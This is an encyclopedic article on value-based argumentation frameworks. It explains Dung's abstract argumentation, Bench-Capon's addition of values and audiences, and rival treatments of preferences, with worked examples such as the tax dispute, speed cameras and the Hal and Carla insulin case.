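# Value-based argumentation and how value preferences affect agreement in a group

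## Formal models of argument and disagreement

Value-based argumentation is a formal method for representing disputes in which the parties know the same arguments but care about different things. It belongs to computational argumentation, a branch of artificial intelligence that represents a debate as a network of arguments, some of which attack others. The value-based version also assigns each argument a value that it promotes or protects, such as life, property or equality, and each party ranks these values in its own order.

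Trevor Bench-Capon (1953–2024) introduced the method at a workshop in 2002 and in a journal article the following year. He trained as a philosopher and spent six years in the British civil service, where he drafted arguments for ministers to use in Parliament, according to *Overview of Trevor Bench-Capon's Research* (Atkinson, Prakken and Wyner, 2013). From 1987 he worked on AI and law at the University of Liverpool. His former colleagues recall in *A tribute to Trevor Bench-Capon (1953–2024)* (Atkinson and Dunne, 2024) that not everyone in the field accepted the idea at first.

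*Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon, 2003) uses the example of a political dispute over taxes. One side wants to raise taxes to promote social equality, and the other wants to lower them to promote enterprise. Each side accepts that the other's policy would have its intended effect, and both regard equality and enterprise as good. They disagree about which matters more. An earlier version of the example, in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon, 2002), adds that neither side is likely to withdraw an argument on hearing the other's. Someone who puts equality first can grant that enterprise deserves a reward, but not at the expense of equality. Real tax debates usually also involve disagreement about how a tax rise would affect growth or poverty. Bench-Capon deliberately leaves those questions out to isolate the disagreement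 that would remain if everyone settled them.

Bench-Capon's view of such disagreements comes from Chaïm Perelman, a philosopher of law. Perelman held that people can disagree over a decision without either side having made a mistake in logic or calculation. They may differ over which rule applies, which ends to consider, or what a value means. In a court case, both sides may present sound arguments, and the judge must still choose between them. The judge cannot prove that the choice is correct, so he or she has to persuade the parties, other judges and the public that it is reasonable, and can do so by appealing to the values the law is meant to protect.

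*Argumentation Theory in Formal and Computational Perspective* (van Eemeren and Verheij, 2017) summarises the standard that Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca set in *The New Rhetoric* (1958). Argumentation is sound if it creates or strengthens the assent of its audience, the people it is meant to persuade. This standard alone is very permissive, since demagogues win assent too. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca therefore distinguished a particular audience, which is an actual person or group, from a universal audience, which embodies reasonableness as the speaker conceives it. Bench-Capon uses "audience" in a much thinner sense, to mean a party or class of parties defined only by its order of preference among values.

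Perfectly rational and fully informed people can go on disagreeing about what to do. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, explain this with the philosopher John Searle's notion of direction of fit. Beliefs about the past and present have to fit the one actual world, so a question of fact has a right answer even if nobody has found it yet. When people act, they try to make the world fit what they want. Many futures are possible, and two people can want different ones without either being irrational.

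### Dung's argumentation framework

A dispute with two arguments is easy to survey. With a dozen arguments, some of them objections to objections, it is no longer obvious which ones a person can hold together, and Bench-Capon took his account of that from the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, defined an argumentation framework as a pair

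AF = ⟨AR, attacks⟩, with attacks ⊆ AR × AR,

where AR is a set of arguments and *attacks* is a set of ordered pairs drawn from it. The pair (A, B) belongs to *attacks* when A is an objection to B. An attack has a direction: A may attack B without B attacking A. The framework records nothing else, neither the premises of an argument nor its plausibility nor who put it forward. One can draw it as a graph, with a point for each argument and an arrow for each attack.

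Dung's first example is an exchange between two people whose countries are at war, about who is to blame for the lack of negotiations. It contains three arguments:

- X, from the first speaker: your government is blocking talks, because it does not recognise mine.
- Y, from the second speaker: your government does not recognise mine either, so it is blocking them too.
- Z, from the first speaker again: your government is a terrorist government (which, if true, would justify not recognising it).

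X and Y attack each other, and Z attacks Y. Nothing attacks Z.

Dung's definitions concern sets of arguments. Let S be any set of arguments from the framework.

S is *conflict-free* if no argument in S attacks an argument in S. The set {X, Z} is conflict-free and {X, Y} is not.

An argument A is *acceptable* with respect to a set of arguments S if, for every argument B that attacks A, some argument in S attacks B. Here X is acceptable with respect to {Z} because only Y attacks X, and Z attacks Y. But Y is not acceptable with respect to any set, since Z attacks it and nothing attacks Z.

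S is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and each of its members is acceptable with respect to S. Three arguments give eight possible sets, of which four are admissible:

| Set | Conflict-free? | Answers every attack on its members? | Admissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ (no arguments) | yes | yes, there is nothing to defend | yes |
| {X} | yes | yes, X attacks Y in return | yes |
| {Z} | yes | yes, Z has no attackers | yes |
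| {X, Z} | yes | yes | yes |
| {Y} | yes | no, Z goes unanswered | no |
| Y together with X, Z or both | no | no, Z goes unanswered | no |

An *extension* is a set of arguments that someone can accept together under a stated rule, called a *semantics*. A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. In the example, {X, Z} is the only one. Every framework has at least one preferred extension, because the empty set is always admissible and Dung proved that every admissible set is contained in a preferred extension. A framework may have several preferred extensions, or its only one may be the empty set.

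The *grounded extension* is more cautious. Write F(S) for the set of all arguments that are acceptable with respect to S. Start from the empty set and apply F again and again:

F(∅) = {Z}, F({Z}) = {X, Z}, F({X, Z}) = {X, Z}.

The first step yields the arguments that have no attackers, the second adds the arguments they defend, and the third changes nothing. The set at which the process stops is the grounded extension. Dung's general definition, which also covers infinite frameworks, defines it as the least fixed point of F, the smallest set that F maps to itself. Every framework has exactly one grounded extension, and in this example it is the same as the preferred extension.

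Dung offered the theory as an account of the old saying that the one who has the last word laughs best. The example fits the saying, since the first speaker wins because nobody answered Z. The result does not depend on whether the charge in Z is true, and a single good reply from the second speaker could overturn it.

### The procedure for graphs without cycles

Some graphs contain no cycles: following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. For these there is a simple way to find the extension by hand, and a medical debate makes a convenient test. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, a retrospective that takes its title from Dung's article, presents the debate with four arguments:

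- A: give the patient the first drug, because the guidelines prescribe it.
- B: give the second drug, because a recent trial found it more effective.
- C: some experts hold that the trial rests on too little evidence.
- D: other experts consider the evidence sufficient.

In the original A and B attack each other, C and D attack each other, and C attacks B. Suppose for the moment that the attacks run one way only, so that D attacks C, C attacks B, and B attacks A. Bench-Capon sets out the procedure for such a graph:

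1. Accept every argument that has no attacker.
2. Delete every argument that an accepted argument attacks, along with the attacks it makes.
3. Go back to step 1 with the arguments that remain, and stop when none are left.

In the first round, D has no attacker, so the procedure accepts D and rejects C. With C gone, nothing attacks B, so in the second round the procedure accepts B and rejects A. The result is {B, D}, and the patient gets the second drug. Without D, the status of every other argument would be reversed. The procedure would accept C, reject B and accept A, and the patient would get the first drug.

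A finite graph without cycles always contains an argument with no attacker. A path traced from any argument to one of its attackers, then to an attacker of that one, can never return to an earlier argument, so it must end. Each round of the procedure therefore removes at least one argument, and the procedure eventually halts. Every argument it accepts either had no attackers or has lost them all to arguments already in the set, so the set defends it. Every argument it deletes has an attacker in the set, so no admissible set could contain both the deleted argument and that attacker. The number of steps grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

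Dung proved that if a framework has no endless chain in which each argument is attacked by the next, its grounded extension is also its only preferred extension. A finite framework meets this condition exactly when it has no cycles. Bench-Capon calls a dispute with a single preferred extension *resoluble*, since only one set of arguments can then be rationally accepted.

### Mutual attack and the two kinds of acceptance

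When attacks form a cycle, there can be more than one acceptable set of arguments. The smallest interesting case is a pair of arguments that attack each other, and the standard example, which Dung also uses, is the Nixon diamond. Richard Nixon was a Republican, which suggests that he was not a pacifist. He was also a Quaker, which suggests that he was. Each argument defends itself by attacking the other, so each forms an admissible set on its own, but the two conflict and cannot belong to the same admissible set. The framework therefore has two preferred extensions with one argument each. The grounded extension is empty, because it is built up from unattacked arguments, and there are none here.

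When there are several preferred extensions, an argument is *credulously acceptable* if it belongs to at least one of them and *sceptically acceptable* if it belongs to all of them. In the Nixon diamond, both arguments are credulously acceptable and neither is sceptically acceptable. The same is true of the medical debate once the missing replies are restored, since its preferred extensions are then {A, C}, {A, D} and {B, D}, and no argument appears in all three. Bench-Capon treats the sceptically acceptable arguments as the consensus between the parties, and calls an argument outside the consensus *defensible* if it is credulously acceptable.

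Sometimes the consensus includes a substantive conclusion. Bench-Capon describes a case in which nobody knows whether a proposition P is true, but there is one argument that P implies Q and another that not-P implies Q. A speaker asserts Q and an opponent denies it. The speaker points out that P implies Q, and the opponent responds by denying P. The speaker replies that not-P also implies Q. The opponent has already asserted not-P, so cannot fall back on P and has to accept Q. Q is in both preferred extensions of the graph, although one contains P and the other contains not-P. Bench-Capon remarks that this is closer to coercion than to persuasion, because the opponent has no rational way to refuse.

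Every argument in that graph has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty and does not contain Q. The two cautious standards therefore differ, although Dung uses the word "sceptical" for the grounded semantics and Bench-Capon uses it for membership in every preferred extension. The rest of this account follows Bench-Capon's usage.

Not every cycle produces a choice. In the war example X and Y attack each other, but Z, which is outside the cycle, settles the matter. When three arguments attack one another in a ring, the only preferred extension is the empty set, because defending any one of them would require accepting its attacker's attacker, which is the argument it attacks. Bench-Capon likens rings of odd length to paradoxes and rings of even length to dilemmas. He proves that a finite framework in which no argument attacks itself can have two or more preferred extensions only if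 it contains a cycle of even length. Cycles also make the computation harder. Deciding whether an argument is credulously acceptable is NP-complete in general, so computer scientists expect no fast method that works in every case.

The tax dispute has the same graph as the Nixon diamond. "Raise taxes, for equality" and "lower taxes, for enterprise" attack each other, and no other argument attacks either one. The grounded semantics accepts neither argument, while the preferred semantics allows either, and the sceptical consensus is empty. So the framework correctly identifies two defensible positions but gives no grounds for choosing between them. A more sophisticated semantics would not help, because swapping the two arguments leaves the graph unchanged, and any rule that uses only the attacks must therefore treat them alike.

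This result is tolerable in Nixon's case because whether he is a pacifist is a question of fact that someone could investigate. The parties to the tax dispute already agree on the facts, so no further observation would settle it. Each party still has a reason for its choice, since one ranks equality above enterprise and the other does the reverse, but Dung's framework cannot represent these rankings. Bench-Capon's extension represents them by attaching a value to each argument and letting each party's ranking of the values determine which attacks succeed.

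## How ranked values decide which attacks succeed

Bench-Capon's extension keeps Dung's arguments and attacks and adds what the tax dispute was missing. A *value-based argumentation framework* has five parts:

VAF = ⟨AR, attacks, V, val, P⟩.

- AR is a finite set of arguments.
- *attacks* is the same relation as in Dung's framework, except that no argument may attack itself.
- V is a set of values with at least one member.
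- *val* is a function that gives each argument exactly one value from V, the one that accepting the argument would promote or defend.
- P is a set of audiences, each of which stands for one ranking of the values.

The parties share the first four parts of the framework. They agree on the arguments, which ones attack which, and which value each one serves, and differ only in how they rank the values. In 2002, Bench-Capon used a single preference relation as the fifth part, so each party had its own framework. The following year he introduced the set of audiences, which makes it possible to ask which arguments every party accepts.

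Write v >ₐ w when audience a ranks value v above value w. Bench-Capon requires this relation to be transitive and never to place a value above itself. He does not require it to cover every pair. The rule for a successful attack is then:

A defeats B for audience a if and only if A attacks B and it is not the case that val(B) >ₐ val(A).

An attack fails only when the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. It succeeds if the attacker's value ranks higher, if the two arguments have the same value, or if the audience has not ranked the two values against each other. If there is only one value, or the audience has no preferences, every attack succeeds and the framework reduces to Dung's. If every argument has its own value, ranking the values amounts to ranking the individual arguments. Bench-Capon expects there to be few values, often only two, so that one preference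 settles many attacks.

### One graph, several frameworks

Removing the attacks that fail for an audience leaves an ordinary framework, ⟨AR, defeatsₐ⟩. Dung's definitions apply to it unchanged and determine which arguments the audience accepts. In the tax dispute, if a party ranks equality above enterprise, the attack on "raise taxes" fails and the attack on "lower taxes" succeeds, so the party's only preferred extension is {raise taxes}. With the opposite ranking, the only preferred extension is {lower taxes}.

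The results are more varied when some attacks run one way only. Atkinson and Bench-Capon analyse a debate about how to reduce deaths on British roads, and a cut-down version with four arguments is enough to show the method:

- Cameras: install speed cameras, to save lives (life).
- Education: train motorists to drive better, to save lives (life).
- Privacy: do not install cameras, because they intrude on privacy (freedom).
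- Cost: do not fund the training, because the government would have to pay for it (budget).

Cameras and Education attack each other as rival policies. Privacy attacks Cameras, and Cost attacks Education. Nothing attacks Privacy or Cost, so every audience accepts those two. Three values allow six complete rankings:

| Ranking | Attacks that fail | Preferred extensions |
|---|---|---|
| budget > life > freedom | Privacy on Cameras | {Cameras, Privacy, Cost} |
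| freedom > life > budget | Cost on Education | {Education, Privacy, Cost} |
| life last (two rankings) | none | {Privacy, Cost} |
| life first (two rankings) | Privacy on Cameras, Cost on Education | {Cameras, Privacy, Cost} and {Education, Privacy, Cost} |

An audience that ranks life last adopts neither policy. If it ranks life first, it can choose either one, but its ranking doesn't determine which, because both policies promote the same value.

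### When a ranking gives exactly one answer

Bench-Capon proved that this kind of tie cannot arise if an audience ranks all the values and no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value. The audience then has exactly one preferred extension, and it is not empty.

The proof shows that every cycle in the graph of attacks contains an attack that fails. The arguments in a cycle have at least two different values, and the audience ranks one of these lowest. At some point in the cycle, an argument with the lowest value must therefore attack one with a higher value. That attack fails, and deleting it breaks the cycle, so the graph of defeats has no cycles. A finite graph without cycles has a single, non-empty preferred extension, which the step-by-step procedure finds.

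The condition about single-value cycles matters in the last row of the table, where Cameras and Education attack each other and both promote life. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The other four rankings contain the same cycle, but Privacy or Cost defeats at least one of the two policies, so there is no choice to make between them.

Two ways of saving lives can compete without anybody having reasoned badly, so Bench-Capon seems too harsh in calling such cycles a sure sign of flawed reasoning (2003). *Abstract Argumentation and Values* (Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2009) has a cycle of this kind in its main example. Two colleagues, Trevor and Katie, are planning a trip to a conference in Paris. They can avoid boredom by travelling together, either by train or by plane. Trevor ranks avoiding boredom first, speed second and comfort third. Although his ranking is complete, he still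 has two preferred extensions, one for each way of travelling together.

The theorem also requires a complete ranking of the values. Bench-Capon's 2003 statement of it omits this condition, although his definition allows unranked pairs and his proof needs a lowest value in every cycle. If a party to the tax dispute has not ranked equality against enterprise, both attacks succeed, the cycle remains, and there are two preferred extensions, as in Dung's framework. If three arguments with three unranked values attack one another in a ring, the only extension is the empty set. The 2009 chapter adds the condition by defining an audience as a complete ranking.

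An incomplete ranking can still settle the outcome. If someone ranks life above freedom but has never compared life with the budget, the attack by Cost on Education succeeds by default, and the result is {Cameras, Privacy, Cost}. For a one-way attack, indecision has the same effect as a preference for the attacker's value. Kaci and van der Torre (2008), in *Preference-based argumentation*, however, allow a party to leave its ranking incomplete only at an early stage of reasoning and require it to commit to an order once it has to compare arguments.

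### Facts as the highest value

Bench-Capon treats fact as a special value that every audience must rank first. (His later work with Atkinson calls it truth.) Facts, such as whether motorists slow down when they see a camera, do not depend on anyone's preferences. If value rankings applied to factual arguments too, a party could protect a favourite policy from unwelcome facts by ranking its value highly, which Bench-Capon describes as wishful thinking. Under his rule, a factual argument's attacks on arguments about other values always succeed, and their attacks on it fail. During a train strike, nobody can accept the argument for taking the train to Paris, however strongly they prefer comfort to speed.

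Facts can be uncertain, so the road debate could also include the arguments "motorists will slow down" and "motorists will not slow down". They attack each other, and the second also attacks Cameras. Because both have the value "fact", their attacks on each other succeed for every audience, and no ranking of values can break the cycle. An audience with the order budget > life > freedom would then have two preferred extensions. One contains Cameras and the claim that motorists will slow down. The other contains the claim that they will not, and neither policy.

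Bench-Capon advises settling the factual dispute before trying to persuade anyone about the values. While the facts are in dispute, persuasion is harder because the listener may adopt whichever version of them is more convenient, so an argument is safe only if it survives under both versions.

The device depends on what an argument is about, not on how good its evidence is. A weakly supported factual claim defeats a value-based argument just as a well-established one does, unless another factual argument counters the claim. So whoever draws the graph has to weigh the evidence first and decide which claims to include.

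### How arguments acquire their values

The framework takes the function *val* as given. Atkinson and Bench-Capon obtain it from an *argumentation scheme*, a standard pattern that people fill in to produce an argument. Older patterns for reasoning about action, which go back to Aristotle, lead from a goal to a means: a traveller has to be in London at 4.15, the 2.30 train will arrive by then, so the traveller should catch it. Such a pattern does not explain why the traveller wants to be in London, and so it offers no way to compare the trip with a different plan. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's scheme separates the consequences of an action from the goal, and the goal from the value behind it:

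In circumstances R, action A would lead to new circumstances S, which would realise goal G and thereby promote value V. Therefore do A.

In the speed camera example, the current circumstances (R) are that many motorists break the speed limit and too many people die on the roads. The action (A) is installing cameras. In the resulting circumstances (S), motorists obey the limit, fewer people die, and there is more intrusion on privacy. The goal is to reduce deaths, and the value is life. The privacy argument uses a similar scheme, described in *The Value of Values* (Atkinson and Wyner, 2013), which advises against an action because it would demote a value.

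Seventeen critical questions accompany the scheme, and each is a way to attack an argument that uses it. For example, an opponent can ask whether the circumstances are as described, whether the action would have the stated consequences, whether there is another way to reach the same goal, whether a side effect would demote some other value, or whether the value is legitimate at all. The question added last is whether other people might act in a way that changes the result, as motorists would if they ignored the cameras. An objection to the stated circumstances or consequences is a factual argument, while an objection about side effects is associated with the value at stake.

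Atkinson and Bench-Capon also model the scheme formally as a diagram of possible states of affairs, with arrows for the combinations of actions that lead from one state to another. Labels on each arrow show whether the change promotes, demotes or does not affect each value. A program can generate arguments and objections from the diagram, but people have to build it and choose the values.

### Arguments that promote several values

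The function *val* assigns only one value to each argument, but an action may serve several values, so the scheme produces a separate argument for each. In the Paris example, one argument is that Katie should fly because flying is faster, and another is that both colleagues should fly because travelling alone is boring.

Separate arguments do not combine to defeat another, however. Suppose a party ranks comfort above both speed and company. Neither an argument for flying based on speed nor one based on company can defeat the party's comfort-based argument for the train, and adding more arguments based on lower-ranked values would not change this. The framework cannot represent someone who would give up comfort for speed and company together but not for either alone.

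Kaci and van der Torre let an argument promote several values, or none. They replace *val* with a function that maps each value to the set of arguments that promote it. The defeat rule must also change. Suppose A promotes red, B promotes both red and blue, and B attacks A. For an audience that prefers red to blue, A's value ranks above one of B's values and level with the other, so the original rule does not determine whether the attack succeeds.

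Their solution is to read "v ranks above w" as a comparison between two sets of arguments. Three readings are available:

- Every argument for v is better than every argument for w. This is what Bench-Capon's framework assumes.
- At least one argument for v is better than every argument for w.
- Every argument for v is better than at least one argument for w.

The first reading is impossible if any argument promotes both values, since that argument would have to be better than itself. The weaker readings avoid this problem but leave more of the ranking undetermined, so Kaci and van der Torre add a default that ranks each argument either as high or as low as possible given the stated preferences.

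The default can determine whether a party accepts an argument whose value it hasn't ranked. Suppose arguments A, B and C each promote a different value, B and C attack each other, and the party has said only that A's value ranks above B's. Placing every argument as high as possible puts C level with A and above B, so C defeats B and the grounded extension is {A, C}. Placing every argument as low as possible puts C level with B, so B and C defeat each other and the grounded extension is {A}.

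### Ranks without weights

Bench-Capon and Atkinson warn against confusing a value with a number that measures an argument's strength, certainty or probability. Values are goods such as liberty or equality, and a ranking shows which of two goods comes first but not by how much. *val* also does not record how far an action promotes its value. Anyone who ranks life above freedom must therefore dismiss the privacy objection, whether the cameras would save one life a year or a thousand.

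Atkinson and Bench-Capon's remedy is to split a value into grades and rank the grades separately. They illustrate it with an old puzzle in which a farmer has to ferry a dog, a chicken and a bag of seeds across a river, one at a time, without leaving the chicken alone with either the dog or the seeds. To solve it, the farmer has to carry the chicken back at one point, which looks like a loss of progress. So they distinguish a minor loss, carrying something back, from a serious one, returning to a situation that has already occurred. The farmer ranks avoiding the serious loss higher than avoiding the minor one, and so makes the backward trip when necessary and solves the puzzle without planning ahead.

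A few grades can be enough to model people's choices. In the Ultimatum Game, one player offers another a share of a sum of money, and if the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Atkinson and Bench-Capon sort the possible offers into four bands instead of tracking every amount. They report that rankings based on three ways of life came very close to the offers and refusals observed in fifteen small-scale societies. Those observations had been public for years, so the match was not a forecast.

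Splitting a value into grades complicates the ranking, because each grade is one more value to rank. Three values have 6 complete rankings, and five have 120. The trade-offs still change in steps, and the person who builds the model has to decide where the steps fall.

### Deleting or reversing a failed attack

In the first row of the road table, the audience accepts both the proposal to install cameras and an objection to it. The smallest such case has two arguments, a and b, where a attacks b, b does not attack a, and the audience ranks b's value above a's. The attack fails, so no defeats remain and the only preferred extension is {a, b}. This set is conflict-free under Bench-Capon's definition because only successful attacks count.

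An extension is supposed to be a coherent point of view. Amgoud and Vesic argue in *Rich preference-based argumentation frameworks* (2014) that deleting failed attacks can make it incoherent, because deletion discards the information that two arguments conflict. In their example, an expert says that a violin is expensive because Stradivari made it, and a three-year-old replies that Stradivari did not make it. The expert's argument is much stronger, so the child's attack fails. If that attack is deleted, the two arguments form a single extension, in which Stradivari both made the violin and did not. Amgoud and Vesic instead reverse the failed attack, so that if a attacks b and the audience prefers b, then b defeats a. When these are the only two arguments, that audience accepts only b, while an audience that ranks a's value higher accepts only a, so the two audiences have no accepted argument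 in common.

The choice between deletion and reversal matters only for one-way attacks. Amgoud and Vesic prove that the two give the same extensions when every attack is mutual, as in the tax dispute.

Reversal has odd results of its own. Kaci, van der Torre and Villata, in *Preference in Abstract Argumentation*, describe a parent who forbids television on a weekday evening because the child has classes. The child says that the classes have been cancelled. If the parent's argument has the higher rank, reversal makes it defeat the child's, although a reasonable parent would now need a different argument. Kaci and colleagues therefore add two more treatments. On the two-argument case the four give:

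| Treatment of the attack from a on b | Who defeats whom | Preferred extensions |
|---|---|---|
| delete it | nobody | {a, b} |
| reverse it | b defeats a | {b} |
| keep it and ignore the preference | a defeats b | {a} |
| keep it and add its reverse | each defeats the other | {a} and {b} |

Ranking facts highest changes the analysis of both stories. The cancellation of the classes is a matter of fact, so the child's attack succeeds under both deletion and reversal. In the violin dispute, both arguments are factual, so they share a value, the attack succeeds, and no contradiction arises. Unfortunately, the framework then accepts only the three-year-old's argument, because it ranks values and does not account for the reliability of speakers. Still, deletion can put an argument and an objection to it in the same extension only if their values differ, so it never does this with a factual argument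 and a factual objection.

For those pairs, Bench-Capon and Atkinson see joint acceptance as an advantage, because people deciding what to do can grant an objection and go ahead anyway. They can take the train because it is pleasanter, for example, while accepting that the plane is quicker. Their own graph does not fully support this, because the arguments for train and plane attack each other, so an audience that prefers comfort rejects the argument from speed altogether. Deletion preserves an overridden argument only when the attack runs one way, as with the objection to cameras. In that case, it is useful to distinguish an overridden objection from a refuted one. Atkinson and Bench-Capon complain that reversal treats an objection that people acknowledge but do not act on as refuted. If life ranks first and money is available for either policy, they would choose education over cameras,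 because education leaves no privacy objection to override.

Modgil and Prakken (2018), in *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences*, take a third position. They treat an attack as both a sign that two arguments are incompatible and a move against one of them, and preferences affect only the second role. So they use all attacks to decide which sets of arguments are conflict-free, but only defeats to decide which sets can defend themselves. In the bare two-argument graph, this forbids {a, b} but gives no reason to choose between a and b, since neither defeats the other. Modgil and Prakken conclude that the real problem is that the arguments have no internal structure.

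Modgil and Prakken give an example with the claims "p", "p and q", and "not p". Suppose a party prefers "not p" to "p", but prefers "p and q" to "not p". Comparing whole arguments makes the attack by "not p" on "p and q" fail, so the party accepts both claims. They instead compare "not p" with the part it attacks, "p", so the attack succeeds. Bench-Capon's *val* labels only whole arguments, so his framework can make that comparison only if whoever draws the graph has already divided the argument into its parts.

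## Conclusions that hold under every ranking of the values

In the road debate, every audience accepted the privacy and cost objections, but only because nothing attacked them. An argument can also have attackers and still be acceptable to every audience, which matters more to a group that has to act together. Bench-Capon sorts arguments by the audiences that accept them:

- An argument is *objectively acceptable* if it belongs to every preferred extension of every audience.
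- It is *subjectively acceptable* if it belongs to some preferred extension of some audience.
- It is *indefensible* if no audience has a preferred extension that contains it.

The definition of subjective acceptance, read literally, also covers objectively acceptable arguments, but Bench-Capon usually keeps the term for arguments that some audiences accept and others reject.

An argument is objectively acceptable if it is accepted under every ordering of the values while the arguments and attacks stay the same. It need not be true, so "objective" has a weaker meaning here than in ordinary speech. In a report written with Paul Dunne, Bench-Capon compares this status to the assent of Perelman's universal audience, although Perelman's speaker had to imagine what reasonable people would accept, whereas objective acceptability can be calculated.

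Sceptical acceptance in Dung's framework, which ignores values, is neither sufficient nor necessary for objective acceptance, which is acceptance under every ranking of the values. Suppose that argument a attacks b and b attacks c, where a promotes the value red, and b and c promote blue. An audience that prefers red accepts {a, c}, and one that prefers blue accepts {a, b}. Without values, the only preferred extension is {a, c}, so c is sceptically accepted even though the audience that prefers blue rejects it. If c also attacks a, the arguments form a cycle and Dung's framework accepts none of them, but both audiences still accept a.

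People can rank the values in opposite orders and still accept the same arguments. In *Agreeing to Differ*, Bench-Capon compares two rings of four arguments, in which a attacks b, b attacks c, c attacks d and d attacks a. If two values alternate around the ring, an audience with one ranking accepts {a, c} and an audience with the opposite ranking accepts {b, d}. If a and b share one value while c and d share the other, both audiences accept {a, c}.

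### Hal, Carla and the insulin

Bench-Capon's main example comes from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman, and the legal scholar George Christie later discussed it. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin in an accident that is not his fault. Before he falls into a coma, he reaches the house of Carla, who is also diabetic. She is out, so he goes in and uses some of her insulin. Was he justified, and does he owe her compensation?

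Bench-Capon represents Coleman's view with three arguments:

- A: Hal was justified, because people may use the property of others to save their own lives (life).
- B: It is wrong to infringe someone else's property rights (property).
- C: If Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights (property).

C attacks B, and B attacks A. Since B and C promote the same value, C defeats B for every audience, and A then has no attacker left. An audience therefore accepts both A and C whether it ranks life or property first, so Hal may take the insulin but has to pay for it.

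Christie did not want to insist on payment. He added an argument based on life:

- D: Hal should be allowed to take the insulin even if he is too poor to pay, because nobody should die of poverty (life).

Christie reasoned that if Hal would owe nothing when poor, he also owes nothing when he can afford to pay, so D attacks C. For the life-first audience, D defeats C, which reinstates B. B cannot defeat A, so this audience accepts {A, B, D}. For the property-first audience, D's attack fails and C still defeats B, so it accepts {A, C, D}. The audiences now disagree about compensation but still agree that Hal was justified. The life-first audience thinks he was justified because life outweighs property, while the property-first audience thinks he was justified because payment makes up for the infringement.

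Suppose someone wants to persuade the life-first audience that Hal must pay. A natural reply to D is:

- E: Poverty is no defence for theft, since states prosecute starving people who steal food (property).

E attacks D, and A attacks E. This doesn't help, because E's attack on D fails for the life-first audience, which continues to accept {A, B, D}. The property-first audience never needed E to protect C. An objection that moves the life-first audience has to appeal to life:

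- F: Hal is endangering Carla's life (life).

F attacks A. C attacks F on the grounds that Carla is in no danger if Hal compensates her properly. For the life-first audience, C's attack fails, F defeats A, and the accepted set is {B, D, E, F}. For the property-first audience, C defeats both B and F, and the accepted set is {A, C, E}. So A, the plea that Hal was saving his life, now succeeds only with people who rank life below property. E is the only argument both audiences accept, and the life-first audience accepts it only because its sole attacker, A, is defeated.

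The usual telling of the story rules F out by stipulating that Hal checks Carla's supplies first:

- G: Carla has plenty of insulin (fact).

G attacks F, and the attack always succeeds because everyone ranks facts highest. Both audiences accept A again, though they still disagree about compensation.

| Version | New attacks | Life first | Property first | Accepted by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coleman | C on B, B on A | {A, C} | {A, C} | A, C |
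| Christie | D on C | {A, B, D} | {A, C, D} | A, D |
| With E and F | E on D, A on E, F on A, C on F | {B, D, E, F} | {A, C, E} | E |
| With G | G on F | {A, B, D, G} | {A, C, E, G} | A, G |

The agreement at the last stage depends on Carla's supplies. If someone adds H, that she does not have enough insulin, then G and H attack each other and each audience has two preferred extensions. The property-first audience accepts A in both. The life-first audience accepts A only if it believes G. If it believes H, it accepts {B, D, E, F, H}. (Bench-Capon's list for this case omits E, but nothing defeats E once A has gone.)

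### Parties that have not made up their minds

For a party that has never compared life with property, every attack succeeds, so in Christie's version D defeats C, B survives, and B defeats A. This undecided party accepts {B, D} and rejects A, although both complete rankings lead to accepting A. If "every audience" includes undecided ones, A is not objectively acceptable.

Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne (2005), in *Audiences in argumentation frameworks*, avoid this by defining the three statuses over complete rankings. An argument is objectively acceptable with respect to an incomplete ranking if it wins under every complete ranking compatible with the incomplete one. This seems the better definition, because it identifies the conclusions that the party will reach however it settles the open comparisons. The mismatch it leaves is awkward, though, because A is objectively acceptable with respect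 to the undecided party but is not in that party's own preferred extension.

Bench-Capon and colleagues also define two such parties as having *grounds for agreement* over an argument if each can complete its ranking in a way that leads it to accept the argument, or if neither can. Otherwise they are *at issue*. The parties may complete their rankings differently, so people who can never share a ranking may still have grounds for agreement.

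In Christie's version, someone who puts property first has grounds for agreement over C with an undecided person, and is at issue over C with someone who puts life first. Grounds for agreement is a weak notion, however, because two undecided people have such grounds over C but may later adopt opposite rankings and disagree about it.

### Chains and lines of argument

One way to find an argument's status is to check every ranking, but in simple graphs Bench-Capon can determine it from the pattern of values. He defines an *argument chain* as a sequence of arguments with the same value in which each argument after the first has only one attacker, the argument before it. The first argument has no attacker inside the chain. All attacks within a chain succeed, so if an audience accepts the first argument, it also accepts the other odd-numbered arguments and rejects the even-numbered ones. If an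 argument outside the chain defeats the first, the audience accepts the even-numbered arguments and rejects the odd-numbered ones.

A *line of argument* for X starts with the chain that ends in X. It continues back to the chain whose last argument attacks the first argument of X's chain, then to the chain that attacks that one, and so on. It stops when there is no further attacker or when the next attacker's value has already occurred in the line. Anything beyond that point cannot affect X, because each chain would need a higher-ranked value than the chain it attacks, and a repeated value would have to rank above itself.

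Suppose that no cycle consists entirely of arguments with the same value and that every argument has at most one attacker. Bench-Capon's theorem then gives the status of X:

- X is objectively acceptable if and only if it has an odd position in its own chain and every other chain in its line has even length.
- X is indefensible if and only if it has an even position in its own chain and every other chain in its line has even length.
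- X is subjectively acceptable if and only if some other chain in its line has odd length.

An even chain blocks an attack because an audience that accepts its first argument rejects its last, which is the one that attacks the next chain. An odd chain ends in an argument that the audience accepts, and that argument's attack can reach X if the values rank progressively higher from X back to the odd chain. An audience that ranks X's own value first stops the attack, so whether X is accepted depends on the ranking.

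Christie's version meets the conditions of the theorem. The chain for A contains only A. The property chain before it consists of C and B, and the line stops there because D returns to the value of life. That chain's length is even, so A is objectively acceptable. B is second in its chain, and the chain before it contains only D, so B is subjectively acceptable. Christie could therefore attack C without undermining his own claim that Hal was justified.

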